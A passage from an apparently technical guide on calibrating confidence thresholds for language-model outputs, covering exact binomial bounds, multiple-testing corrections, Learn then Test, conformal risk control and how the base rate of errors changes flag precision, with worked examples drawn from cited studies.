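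Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) calculated this effect exactly for a published rule in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*. The rule picks the loosest threshold at which the number of errors, plus one as a safety margin, is at most a set share of the accepted outputs. They set the share at 20% and designed a population in which calibration sets of 25 outputs lead to an average error rate of 20.8% among accepted outputs, slightly over the limit despite the margin.

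### The exact binomial bound

The usual remedy is to compare the target with an upper bound on the true error rate rather than with the measured rate. If the developer fixes the threshold in advance, the number of errors among n accepted outputs follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The exact Clopper-Pearson upper bound, published in 1934, is the highest true error rate at which the observed number of errors would still be reasonably likely.

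1. Choose δ, the acceptable chance that the bound is too low. For 90% confidence, δ is 10%.
2. Count the accepted outputs, n, and the wrong ones among them, k.
3. For a trial error rate p, calculate the chance of seeing k errors or fewer: Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i outputs from n.
4. Raise p until that chance falls to δ. That value of p is the upper bound.

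With no errors, the sum reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. At a true error rate of 10%, the chance of seeing no errors is 10.9% in 21 accepted cases and 9.8% in 22. The developer therefore needs 22 accepted cases without an error to show with 90% confidence that the rate is below 10%. The table gives the number of accepted cases needed when the developer finds some errors.

| Errors found | To show a rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
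|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 45 | 230 |
| 1 | 38 | 77 | 388 |
| 2 | 52 | 105 | 531 |
| 5 | 91 | 184 | 926 |

The first row gives the minimum sample size, and a good system can easily fail the test at that size. If the true error rate among accepted outputs is 2%, a sample of 45 has only a 40% chance of containing no errors. A sample of 184, which allows up to five errors, has an 83% chance of showing that the rate is below 5%. The developer has to choose the sample size in advance, because adding cases until the bound drops below the target amounts to repeating the test until the system passes.

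These are counts of accepted outputs. If a threshold accepts one output in five, the developer has to check about 225 outputs to get 45 accepted ones. A developer who has already fixed the threshold can save work by checking a random sample of the accepted outputs only.

Some papers use Hoeffding's bound, which is simpler but needs far more data at low error rates. It adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the measured rate, so with no errors it takes 116 accepted cases to show a rate below 10%, 461 for 5% and 11,513 for 1%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) compared it with the Clopper–Pearson bound on language models that answered questions, using 100 random splits of the questions into calibration and test halves. For the model Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA, with a limit of 5% errors, Hoeffding's bound gave no acceptable threshold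 in any split. The Clopper–Pearson bound gave one in every split, and on average 62% of the test answers were accepted, of which 4.0% were wrong.

### The price of trying many thresholds

The 90% confidence holds for one threshold, chosen before the developer looks at the calibration results. But developers want the loosest threshold that meets the target. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls this choice "the central calibration problem". Finding that threshold means testing many candidates, and each additional test raises the chance that one passes by luck without meeting the target.

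The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidate thresholds. With 20 candidates and an overall δ of 10%, each threshold must be tested at 0.5%. Showing that the error rate is below 10% then takes 51 accepted cases without an error, instead of the 22 needed for a single candidate. A 5% target takes 104 such cases, and a 1% target takes 528. The requirement grows slowly as candidates are added, so even 1,001 candidates require only 88 cases for a 10% target.

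The correction can still change the result. The 1,000 outputs used earlier to compare the six rules have ten possible thresholds, including the one that accepts every output. The table shows four of these thresholds for a developer who wants at most 3% of accepted outputs to be wrong.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Measured error rate | 90% upper bound | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 3% |
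|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 500 | 9 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| 0.3 | 650 | 18 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 42% |
| 0.4 | 750 | 26 | 3.5% | 4.5% | 81% |

A threshold of 0.3 meets the target on its measured rate, but its upper bound is 3.8%, so the data do not support choosing it. The upper bound for 0.2 is 2.8%, which would be good enough if the developer had fixed that threshold in advance. After a search over all ten candidates, the Bonferroni correction requires the chance in the last column to be at most 1%, and no threshold meets that requirement.

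A developer can avoid the correction by splitting the data. Baghi (2026), in *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition*, picks a threshold on one half of the calibration set by any method, then tests that threshold once on the other half with the exact bound. If the threshold fails, the system declines to answer. The test has fewer cases to work with, but it doesn't need a stricter confidence level. In the example, the second half might contain 250 outputs that score below 0.2, four of them wrong. The upper bound would be 3.2%, so 0.2 would fail this test as well.

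### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a set of hypothesis tests. The developer lists the candidate thresholds in advance, starts by assuming that each one's error rate is above the target, and calculates a p-value for each. If accepted outputs are scored only as right or wrong, the p-value is the chance in the last column of the table. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold's error rate is not above the target.

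The developer certifies every threshold whose p-value is small enough after a correction for the number of tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the certified thresholds meet the target. The developer can therefore use the same data to pick the certified threshold that accepts the most outputs, without a further correction.

Fixed-sequence testing is an alternative to the Bonferroni correction. Before seeing the calibration results, the developer decides on an order for the thresholds, usually from strictest to loosest. The developer then tests each threshold at the full δ and stops at the first failure. In the example, 0.1 passes at 2.0%, 0.2 passes at 6.7% and 0.3 fails at 42%. This certifies 0.2, with a coverage of 50%, while Bonferroni certified no threshold on the same data.

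Each threshold can be tested at the full δ because the procedure stops at the first one it fails to certify. It can therefore certify a bad threshold only if it certifies the earliest bad one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most δ. In experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues, fixed-sequence testing certified considerably more than Bonferroni.

The stopping rule can also end the search too early. The strictest thresholds accept few outputs, and with fewer than 22 accepted cases, even zero errors cannot establish an error rate below 10%, so a search that starts at such a threshold fails its first test and stops. In an image-classification experiment with 5,000 calibration images and 1,001 thresholds, Angelopoulos and colleagues skipped every threshold that accepted fewer than 25 images.

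Even with enough checked cases, the procedure can miss a threshold that would pass, because the error rate among accepted outputs may not fall steadily as the threshold tightens. Suppose the target is 5% and the strictest threshold accepts 60 outputs, three of them confident errors. The upper bound on its error rate is 10.8%, so testing stops there. The next threshold, which accepts 300 outputs with six errors, would have passed with an upper bound of 3.5%, but it is never tested.

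One solution is to start the sequence at several points and divide δ among them. Zong and colleagues tried this on GPT-5 mini's stated confidence in its answers to PopQA questions, with ten starting points and 101 possible thresholds. They required 95% confidence and used about 2,850 questions for calibration. With a prompt offering a gain for correct answers and an equal loss for wrong ones, the ten-start version accepted 23% of new answers at a 20% error limit, compared with 20% under Bonferroni. The full prompt added a reward for declining and principles about honesty. With that prompt and the same limit, the ten-start version certified no threshold, while Bonferroni certified one that accepted 16% of answers, of which 14% were wrong. Neither method is always better, and the developer has to choose between them before seeing the results.

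The stopping rule is easy to omit. Dong and Shinnou cite fixed-sequence testing to justify using the full δ at every threshold, but their printed algorithm continues past failures and keeps the loosest threshold that passes. If testing doesn't stop at the first failure, the chance of certifying a bad threshold can exceed δ. Their formal guarantee covers a version with the Bonferroni correction.

### Conformal risk control

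Conformal risk control limits an average loss on new cases. It works directly when tightening the threshold can never increase the loss. The share of all outputs that are both accepted and wrong meets this condition, because flagging more outputs can't increase it. The error rate among accepted outputs doesn't meet it, because that rate can rise as the threshold tightens.

For that loss, the method picks the loosest threshold at which

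(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of checked outputs, including flagged ones, and α is the limit. The extra 1 treats the next output as an accepted error. With the 1,000 outputs and a limit of 2%, a threshold of 0.3 gives 19/1,001, or 1.9%, while 0.4 gives 27/1,001, or 2.7%. The method therefore picks 0.3.

The 2% is a share of all outputs, not just the accepted ones. Among accepted outputs, the measured error rate at a threshold of 0.3 is 2.8%. The gap between the two rates widens as the system accepts a smaller share of its outputs. If a system accepts 10% of its outputs and half of those are wrong, accepted errors make up 5% of all outputs. That meets a 5% limit, but a user who relies on an accepted output has a 50% chance of being misled.

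The same formula isn't reliable for the accepted error rate, because that rate can rise or fall as the threshold increases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) notes that the original method can fail arbitrarily badly for such losses, and derives new guarantees from how much the chosen threshold changes when one case is added to or removed from the calibration set. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) instead restricts the search to a finite list of thresholds. The average loss can then exceed the limit, but the bound on the excess grows only logarithmically with the number of thresholds and shrinks as the calibration set grows.

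These guarantees also average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. Suppose half of all calibration sets led to a threshold with a loss of 1% and the other half to one with a loss of 9%. The method would meet an average limit of 5%, but half of developers would have a threshold whose loss is well above that limit. Learn then Test gives the stronger guarantee that at most a share δ of calibration sets lead to a threshold whose loss exceeds the limit.

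### What a guarantee covers

A typical guarantee from Learn then Test is that, with 90% confidence, at most 5% of accepted outputs are wrong. The 5% limit applies to the average error rate over accepted outputs from the same source as the calibration set, and the guarantee no longer holds if that source changes. The 90% refers to the procedure for choosing the threshold. If many developers each drew their own calibration set and followed this procedure, no more than about one in ten would get a threshold whose error rate exceeds 5%.

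The one-in-ten chance of failure is calculated over all calibration sets, including those that certify no threshold and so can't break the limit. Among developers who do get a threshold, the share of bad ones can be higher. In Dong and Shinnou's test of Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, with a 5% limit, 86 of the 100 splits gave no threshold. In the other 14, an average of 5.5% of accepted answers were wrong. A 10% chance of failure would allow about ten bad thresholds in 100 splits, which could be most of those 14. The missing stopping rule may also have contributed to the average exceeding the limit. A developer who keeps drawing new calibration sets until one certifies a threshold can't rely on the stated confidence.

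Baghi writes that the method controls risk "over a population of future cases, not for any single prediction". Under this guarantee, outputs just below the threshold can still be much riskier than the average.

A threshold calibrated on all cases together can still exceed the error limit in a subgroup. Baghi studied systems that start with some of their inputs and can obtain more, such as extra sensor readings, and grouped cases by which inputs the system had when it stopped. With a limit of 10%, calibrating on all groups together left one group with an error rate of 14.5%. When each group had its own threshold and test, the highest error rate in any group was 3.4%, and the share of cases answered was about the same (35.0% against 34.2%). An error here means that the system's answer differed from the one a model would give with every input, so these rates don't measure accuracy against the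 truth.

Each guarantee needs its own set of checked cases. To show with 90% confidence that a group's error rate is below 5%, a developer needs at least 45 accepted cases from that group with no errors, or 450 cases for ten groups. To be 90% confident in all ten results at once, the developer needs 90 error-free cases per group with a Bonferroni correction, or 900 in total.

Other methods guarantee that the error rate stays within a limit on average over many batches, though an individual batch can exceed it. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) does this for labels that AI systems assign to data. The method uses mistakes found in checked labels to estimate how many errors a threshold would accept in a new batch. Suppose 20% of the checked labels were wrong and 10% of those mistakes scored below the threshold. A new batch of 1,000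 labels should then contain about 20 accepted errors (1,000 × 0.20 × 0.10). If the threshold accepts 600 labels, the estimated error rate is 3.3%. The method chooses the loosest threshold that keeps a similar estimate within the limit. On a set of difficult mathematics problems with a 5% limit, 4.7% of accepted labels were wrong, compared with 11.3% for another method.

### When no threshold passes

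A poor uncertainty score lowers coverage, sometimes to zero, but the guarantee still holds. The table shows the results of three 2026 studies on data they had not used to choose the threshold. The figures for GPT-5 mini use the Bonferroni correction and the prompt without a reward for declining.

| System and task | Error limit | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, PopQA (Zong and colleagues) | 10% | none | – |
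| | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| | 30% | 43% | 24% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA (Dong and Shinnou) | 5% | 39% | 4.1% |
| | 10% | 61% | 9.0% |
| Vicuna-7B, CommonsenseQA (Dong and Shinnou) | 5% | none in 100 splits | – |
| Heart-recording classifier (Baghi) | 10% | 71% | 7.4% |

The realised error rate is below the limit in every row with accepted outputs. This is expected, because the bound allows for the chance that the calibration set has an unusually low error rate. For the heart recordings, an "error" is a disagreement with a cardiologist's diagnosis.

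Zong and colleagues attribute the failure at the 10% limit to the small calibration set and the Bonferroni correction. More data would help only if GPT-5 mini's most confident answers were accurate enough to meet that limit. At the 20% limit, the threshold accepted a fifth of the model's answers, and 13% of those were wrong, so a threshold for the 10% limit would probably have to be much stricter.

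Whether a usable threshold can be found can depend more on how well the score separates right from wrong outputs than on the model's accuracy. *SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) studied agents that operate software by clicking on a screen. For each instruction, the system sampled ten possible click positions and measured their spread. It carried out a click if the spread was below a threshold and otherwise passed the instruction to a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro. At error limits of 34%, 38% and 42%, the paper found no acceptable threshold for GTA1-7B but found one at each limit for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which was less accurate overall (42% of clicks correct, compared with 47%). The score separated right and wrong clicks much better for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, with an AUROC of 0.80 compared with 0.63 for GTA1-7B.

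When a threshold existed, sending uncertain clicks to a second model could be more accurate than using either model alone. At the 34% limit, Holo1.5-7B combined with Gemini was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for Holo1.5-7B and 53.3% for Gemini. The researchers did not correct for the number of thresholds they tried when searching for the loosest one that passed, so the real confidence may be below the stated 95%.

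A good AUROC doesn't guarantee coverage either. Wang, Ye and colleagues developed a corrected version of the rule they had criticised, which starts from a certified threshold and loosens it by a limited amount. With a 20% limit on the error rate, it accepted 78% of Qwen2.5-32B's answers on CommonsenseQA, of which 7.8% were wrong. On TriviaQA, it accepted only 0.4% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers, although the AUROC was roughly 0.8 in both cases. The method needs a starting threshold with reasonable coverage and an error rate well below the limit, and such thresholds were harder to find on TriviaQA.

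A threshold with a guaranteed detection rate can also fail by flagging nearly every answer. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) set thresholds to catch 95% of the false answers from systems that answer questions using retrieved documents. The score measured how closely an answer matched the documents in meaning. When the false answers had been swapped in from other questions, the threshold caught 96% of them and raised no false alarms. On HaluEval, a collection of subtler errors written by ChatGPT, it caught 94.5%, close to the target, but flagged every correct answer. GPT-4o mini, asked to judge the same kind of answers, caught only 67% of the errors but flagged only 7% of correct answers. At a detection rate similar to GPT-4o mini's, the matching score flagged about 78% of correct answers.

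Some limits are out of reach at a given coverage whatever the score. Let μ be the base rate and α the limit on the accepted error rate. A perfect score flags only wrong outputs, so if it flags a share a of all outputs, the accepted error rate is (μ − a)/(1 − a). Keeping this at or below α requires

a ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

With a base error rate of 20% and an error limit of 5%, even a perfect score must flag at least 15.8% of outputs, and any real score must flag more. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends calculating this minimum before choosing a threshold. Kotte tested 716 combinations of language model, dataset, score and error limit, and certified between 51 and 80 of them, depending on the bound. On a data-extraction task with an average error of about 3%, the system could accept every output. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, the models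 were wrong about 80% of the time. Meeting a 10% limit there would require flagging at least 78% of answers even with a perfect score, and Kotte could not certify any threshold at a 20% limit.

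## How the base rate of errors changes what a label means

A rule can catch the same share of errors and flag the same share of correct outputs in two settings, yet its labels can have very different error rates because the base rate of errors differs. When errors are rare, even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms, since most outputs are correct. More errors end up in the accepted band when errors are common.

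### The same rule at three base rates

The rule in the first example flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. If those rates hold when only 2% of 1,000 answers are wrong, the rule flags 14 of the 20 wrong answers and 98 of the 980 correct ones. Only 14 of the 112 flagged answers, or 12.5%, are wrong.

| Base rate | Wrong, flagged | Correct, flagged | Flag precision | Wrong, accepted | Correct, accepted | Accepted error rate |
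|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 | 98 | 12.5% | 6 | 882 | 0.7% |
| 20% | 140 | 80 | 64% | 60 | 720 | 7.7% |
| 50% | 350 | 50 | 87.5% | 150 | 450 | 25% |

The rows could describe three versions of one model, with the newest at the top. As the model improves, false alarms grow from 12.5% of all flags to 36% and then 87.5%. The detector is unchanged, but it has fewer errors to find and more correct answers to flag by mistake. Someone who tracked only flag precision would think the detector had got worse, although the system now lets through 6 errors per 1,000 answers instead of 150.

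To keep flag precision at 64% while the base rate falls from 20% to 2%, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 10% to about 0.8% and still catch the same share of errors. A new model may also change the detection and false alarm rates.

Base rates vary at least this much between real tasks. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) measured how often ten language models gave false answers on eight sets of questions. Across the 80 pairings of model and question set, the base rate ranged from 4% to 78%, with a median of 27%. With the example's detection and false alarm rates, 1.4% of accepted answers would be wrong at the lowest base rate and 54% at the highest. At the same detection and false alarm rates, a label meaning "at least 90% right" would be accurate only for base rates up to 25%.

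### The formula and its odds form

Let π be the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. A share πD of all outputs is wrong and flagged, and a share (1 − π)F is correct and flagged. Therefore

flag precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

The same reasoning for accepted outputs gives

accepted error rate = π(1 − D) / (π(1 − D) + (1 − π)(1 − F))

The calculation is simpler with odds, which here means the number of wrong outputs for each correct one. A base rate of 20% is 200 wrong answers to 800 correct ones, or odds of 0.25. A label multiplies those odds by a fixed number:

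odds of error if flagged = π/(1 − π) × D/F

odds of error if accepted = π/(1 − π) × (1 − D)/(1 − F)

In the example, a flag multiplies the odds of an error by 0.70/0.10, or 7, and acceptance multiplies them by 0.30/0.90, or one third. At a base rate of 20%, the odds start at 0.25, and a flag raises them to 0.25 × 7 = 1.75. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability of an error, which is 1.75/2.75, or 64%.

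Most flags are false alarms when the base odds of an error are below F/D, which here is one seventh, or a base rate of 12.5%. When errors are very rare, flag precision is roughly π × D/F, where π is the base rate, so halving the base rate nearly halves the precision.

The two labels also benefit from different improvements. Halving the false alarm rate from 10% to 5% doubles the odds that a flagged output is wrong, from 7 times the base odds to 14 times. Raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% would only increase them to 10 times. For accepted outputs, halving the false alarm rate barely changes the odds of error, while raising the detection rate from 70% to 85% halves them.

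### Checking citations for fabrications

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested tools that academic conferences now use to screen papers for fabricated citations. Some test entries came unchanged from real papers, and the researchers altered or invented the rest. The rates below come from each tool's verdict that an entry is valid or fabricated, not from a threshold set on an uncertainty score. The same arithmetic applies in both cases, because it needs only the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the share of entries that are fabricated.

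GPT-5.1, working without a database, caught 83.7% of the fabricated entries and wrongly flagged 41.1% of the valid ones. If a conference used it to check 10,000 references, of which 2% were fabricated, it would flag 167 of the 200 fabricated references and 4,028 of the 9,800 valid ones. Only 4.0% of the flagged references would be fabricated, compared with 2% of all references, because a flag multiplies the odds of fabrication by only 2.04.

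The table shows how flag precision changes for four of the tools. In the main test set, 54% of entries were fabricated.

| Tool | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Flag precision at 54% fabricated | At 5% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 92% | 33.4% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 87% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 71% | 9.7% | 4.0% |
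| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 61% | 6.4% | 2.6% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 has the highest detection rate in the table and the lowest flag precision. Gemini 2.5 Pro misses more than half of the fabrications, but its flags are the most likely to be right. The tools rank in the same order by precision at every base rate, because that order depends only on D/F.

Giving GPT-5.1 access to bibliographic databases raised its detection rate to 96.7% but also raised its false alarm rate to 47.8%. The ratio of the two is 2.02, almost the same as before, so at a 2% base rate, still only 4.0% of flags would be correct. Kim and colleagues found that the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although each database lacks some real papers.

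The researchers got much better results by running their own rule-based program first and sending only its undecided cases to a language model with database access. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the combination caught 99.0% of fabrications and wrongly flagged 3.7% of valid entries. Even so, at a 2% base rate of fabrication, only about 35% of flagged entries would be fabricated. The researchers developed the program alongside the test, so they treat its results as an upper bound.

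The 2% base rate is an estimate and may be too high. The company GPTZero audited 4,841 papers accepted at the NeurIPS 2025 conference and found fabricated citations in 53 of them (1.1%). The share of individual references that were fabricated must be lower if most references in those papers were real. At a base rate of 0.5%, only 1.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right.

The false alarm rate also varies. It rose to 75.9% when Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them too recent to be in its training data. At that rate, even a tool that caught every fabrication would have a flag precision of 2.6% at a 2% base rate.

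### One detector on three sets of dates

The HALLMARK precisions at 2% and 5% are calculated, but Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the base rate's effect on precision directly. They used a detector that searches share-index futures prices for signs of economic announcements and flags a date when the price moves sharply within two minutes. Its threshold applies to price moves, not model uncertainty. Official calendars show which flagged dates had an announcement.

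| Dates searched | Share with an announcement | Flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 US Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 126 | 100% |
| 200 first Fridays of the month | 82% | 122 | 91% |
| 1,569 mid-month business days | 10.5% | 596 | 18.3% |

The formula predicts that 17.7% of flags on the mid-month dates will be right, close to the measured 18.3%. Averaging the first two precisions would give a prediction of about 95%. The test of the formula is only partly independent, because the researchers used the detection rate measured on each set of dates. But that rate was almost the same on the first Fridays and the mid-month days, at about two thirds, so it can't explain why precision fell from 91% to 18.3%.

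The detector's formula compared a two-minute price move with the typical variation over one second, so it would flag about 36% of ordinary periods. Testing on Federal Reserve dates could not reveal this serious fault, because every date had an announcement and there were no ordinary dates to flag by mistake. Even a detector that flagged dates at random would have had 100% precision on this test.

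### Correcting a label for a new base rate

If a developer knows the new base rate, the odds form gives a correction for every score or band:

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives this correction from Bayes' rule. The odds that an output with a given score is wrong equal the base odds of error multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how common the score is among wrong outputs divided by how common it is among correct ones. If the ratio stays the same when the base odds change, the developer can correct the odds for each score by dividing them by the old base odds and multiplying by the new ones.

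Lowering the base rate of errors from 20% to 2% multiplies all the odds of error by 0.082 (0.0204/0.25). Raising it from 20% to 50% multiplies them by 4. The table applies both corrections to the flagged answers and the four slices of accepted answers from the earlier calibration example.

| Answers | Error rate at a base rate of 20% | Corrected to 2% | Corrected to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least uncertain | 2% | 0.2% | 7.5% |
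| Next | 7% | 0.6% | 23% |
| Next | 18% | 1.8% | 47% |
| Just under the threshold | 25% | 2.6% | 57% |
| Flagged | 64% | 12.5% | 87.5% |

The best threshold changes with the base rate, even though the rows stay in the same order. Under the earlier cost rule, an answer is worth checking when its probability of error is above 5%. At a base rate of 2%, only the flagged answers meet that condition. At 20%, all but the least uncertain slice do, and at 50%, every answer does.

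The developer must still estimate the new base rate. Suppose people check a random sample of 200 new outputs and find four wrong. The estimate is 2%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 5.0%. With the example's detection and false alarm rates, flag precision could be from about 5% to 27%.

The share of outputs flagged gives another estimate, which needs no new checks. If that share is q, then

π = (q − F)/(D − F)

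If a rule flags 11.2% of new answers, the implied base rate of errors is (0.112 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10), or 2%. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) credits a more general version of this method to Lipton and colleagues in 2018. When errors are rare, the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the false alarm rate. If the base rate is 2% but the false alarm rate has risen unnoticed from 10% to 12%, the rule flags 13.2% of answers and the formula gives 5.3%.

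### What has to stay the same

The correction assumes that the proportions of wrong and correct outputs may change, but the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. Iqbal and colleagues give a similar example with types of message instead of errors. After a service outage, complaints rise from one in ten of a bank's messages to four in ten, but the complaints themselves look the same as before.

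One study simulated changes in the base rate by resampling test data, which guaranteed that only the base rate changed, as the correction it was testing assumes. The correction needs no labelled examples, and the study applied it to Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability to each option on a list. It reduced the average calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 on hate speech, but had no clear effect on three other datasets. On the two datasets where it helped, recalibrating on labelled examples reduced the error much more. Even when only the base rate changes, correcting for it can't fully repair probabilities that were poorly calibrated to begin with.

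In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) tested the correction on a real change rather than a simulated one. A program predicted partway through a task whether a coding agent would succeed, and Cao applied it to agents it had not been trained on. When it predicted failure, the gap between predicted and actual failure rates was 0.106 across all agents. Correcting for each new agent's actual base rate reduced the gap to 0.042. Some agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, still had gaps of at least 0.10, so the change in base rate explained much of the problem but not all of it.

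*Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) argues that a single correction is often sufficient, because many changes mainly affect how often the model is right and leave the ranking of easy and hard cases informative. The correction adds one constant to every output's log-odds, which multiplies all the odds by the same number. But a score can still rank outputs well after its distributions have changed, and a single constant may then give the right average error rate but the wrong rate for each band.

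Harder questions often change the scores that right and wrong answers receive, as well as the number of errors. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports the average confidence that a language model stated on several sets of questions. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the average was 0.70 for right answers and 0.34 for wrong ones. On MuSiQue, a harder set that also requires combining several facts, the averages were 0.39 and 0.21. The model was therefore almost as doubtful about its right answers on MuSiQue as about its wrong answers on 2WikiMultihopQA. A threshold between the two 2WikiMultihopQA averages could flag many correct MuSiQue answers, and a correction based only on the number of errors would not account for that.

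The correction can overestimate or underestimate the error rate among accepted answers. For the example rule at a base rate of 50%, it predicts that 25% of accepted answers are wrong. If harder questions make the model less confident in all its answers, the rule might flag 85% of wrong answers and 30% of correct ones, and 18% of accepted answers would be wrong. If the model is instead confident in many of its new mistakes, the rule might flag only 40% of wrong answers and still 10% of correct ones, and 40% of accepted answers would be wrong.

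A label that marks unanimous answers as trustworthy can be much less reliable on harder questions. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers to each medical question. On MedQA, all eight agreed on 59% of questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On the harder MedXpertQA, all eight agreed on 29% of questions, and 79.0% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

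A model can become more overconfident on harder questions even if the premise holds and difficulty doesn't change how it scores right and wrong answers. Suppose its confidence averages 0.90 on right answers and 0.70 on wrong ones, whatever the difficulty. If 80% of its answers are right, its average confidence is 0.86, or 6 percentage points too high. If only 50% are right, the average is 0.80, or 30 points too high. If 98% are right, the average is about 0.90, or 8 points too low. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this pattern in people as the "hard-easy" effect. In this example, the change in the base rate is enough to produce it. To test the premise, the developer has to check some new outputs, then compare the scores of the right ones with those of right outputs in the old data, and do the same for the wrong ones.

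### Why half-wrong benchmarks mislead

Many benchmarks contain roughly equal numbers of right and wrong items, which helps researchers measure both the detection rate and the false alarm rate without checking thousands of items. But a precision or accuracy figure from such a benchmark applies to a setting where about half of all outputs are wrong. If errors are rarer in real use, the benchmark overstates flag precision. It also overstates the error rate among accepted outputs, which in the first table is 25% at a base rate of 50% but 0.7% at a base rate of 2%.

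Two detectors can also have the same accuracy on a balanced benchmark but make very different errors. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested detectors of AI-generated images on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated faces. One detector missed 99 generated faces and wrongly flagged 7 real ones. Another, which combined several detectors, missed 40 and wrongly flagged 66. Each made 106 mistakes, so both had an accuracy of 94.7%.

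Suppose each detector checks 10,000 images, of which 1% are generated. The first would catch 90 of the 100 generated images and wrongly flag 69 real ones, so 56.5% of its flags would be correct. The second would catch 96 but wrongly flag 653, so only 12.8% of its flags would be correct. Real images outnumber generated ones 99 to 1 here, so the false alarm rate matters far more than it did on the benchmark. These figures assume that the benchmark rates carry over, which is doubtful. The real and generated faces had been compressed differently, and on a second set of 80 screenshots, Singh and colleagues could not distinguish either detector's performance from guessing.

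F1-scores also depend on the base rate. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) applied thresholds from other subject areas to answers from small language models. F1, calculated here for the flagged answers, was 0.82 to 0.85 in an area where 93% of answers were wrong and 0.06 in one where 2.5% were wrong. Flagging every answer would have scored 0.96 in the first area, better than the thresholds did, and 0.05 in the second. The second area had only five wrong answers, too few to judge the detectors there.

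A developer can avoid these problems by reporting the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, then calculating flag precision for the base rate expected in use. The benchmark needs enough correct items to measure a low false alarm rate. If a detector catches 90% of errors and flags none of 100 correct items, its precision on the benchmark is 100%. But by the exact bound from the previous section, its false alarm rate could be as high as 2.3% at 90% confidence. At a base rate of 1%, flag precision could then be as low as 29%.

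## Using a threshold on new data or a new model

A threshold usually behaves as expected on new outputs from the same source. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) used a random half of its test questions to set thresholds at which language models would decline a chosen share. On the other half, the share declined missed its target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. When the source changes, the error rate among accepted outputs can shift, and so can the share flagged, which changes the reviewers' workload. Three kinds of change matter, apart from a pure change in the base rate.

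On new data, the distribution of scores may change while outputs with any given score are wrong as often as before. The share of outputs flagged then changes. The error rate among accepted outputs can also change, because more of them may score near the threshold, but it stays between the error rates at the safest and riskiest accepted scores.

Alternatively, the relation between score and correctness may change, so that outputs with the same score are wrong more often. The error rate among accepted outputs then rises, but the share flagged may stay the same.

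A replaced model can have a new scale of scores as well as new errors, so the developer can't rely on either figure.

The table applies the first two changes to the 1,000 answers whose accepted slices had error rates of 2%, 7%, 18% and 25%.

| Change | Flagged | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 7.7% |
| More inputs with high scores (200, 200, 150 and 160 answers in the four slices) | 29% | 12.0% |
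| Twice as many errors in every accepted slice | 22% | 15.4% |

In the second row, a threshold based on the cost of errors and checks is still correct because each score implies the same chance of error as before, though the developer needs more reviewers. In the third row, the developer needs a new threshold but can't tell this from the scores.

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a model that picks from a list of options and reports its confidence. In one group of answers, its average confidence was 0.95, but only 72.2% of the answers were correct. A rule that accepts every answer with confidence above 0.9 would let these errors through without any sign of a problem.

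Correcting the scores using old data may not help on new data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a correction to token probabilities that worked well on data like the calibration data. But when the correction was fitted on one set of maths problems and used on another, it did worse than the uncorrected probabilities.

### A new model or a new prompt

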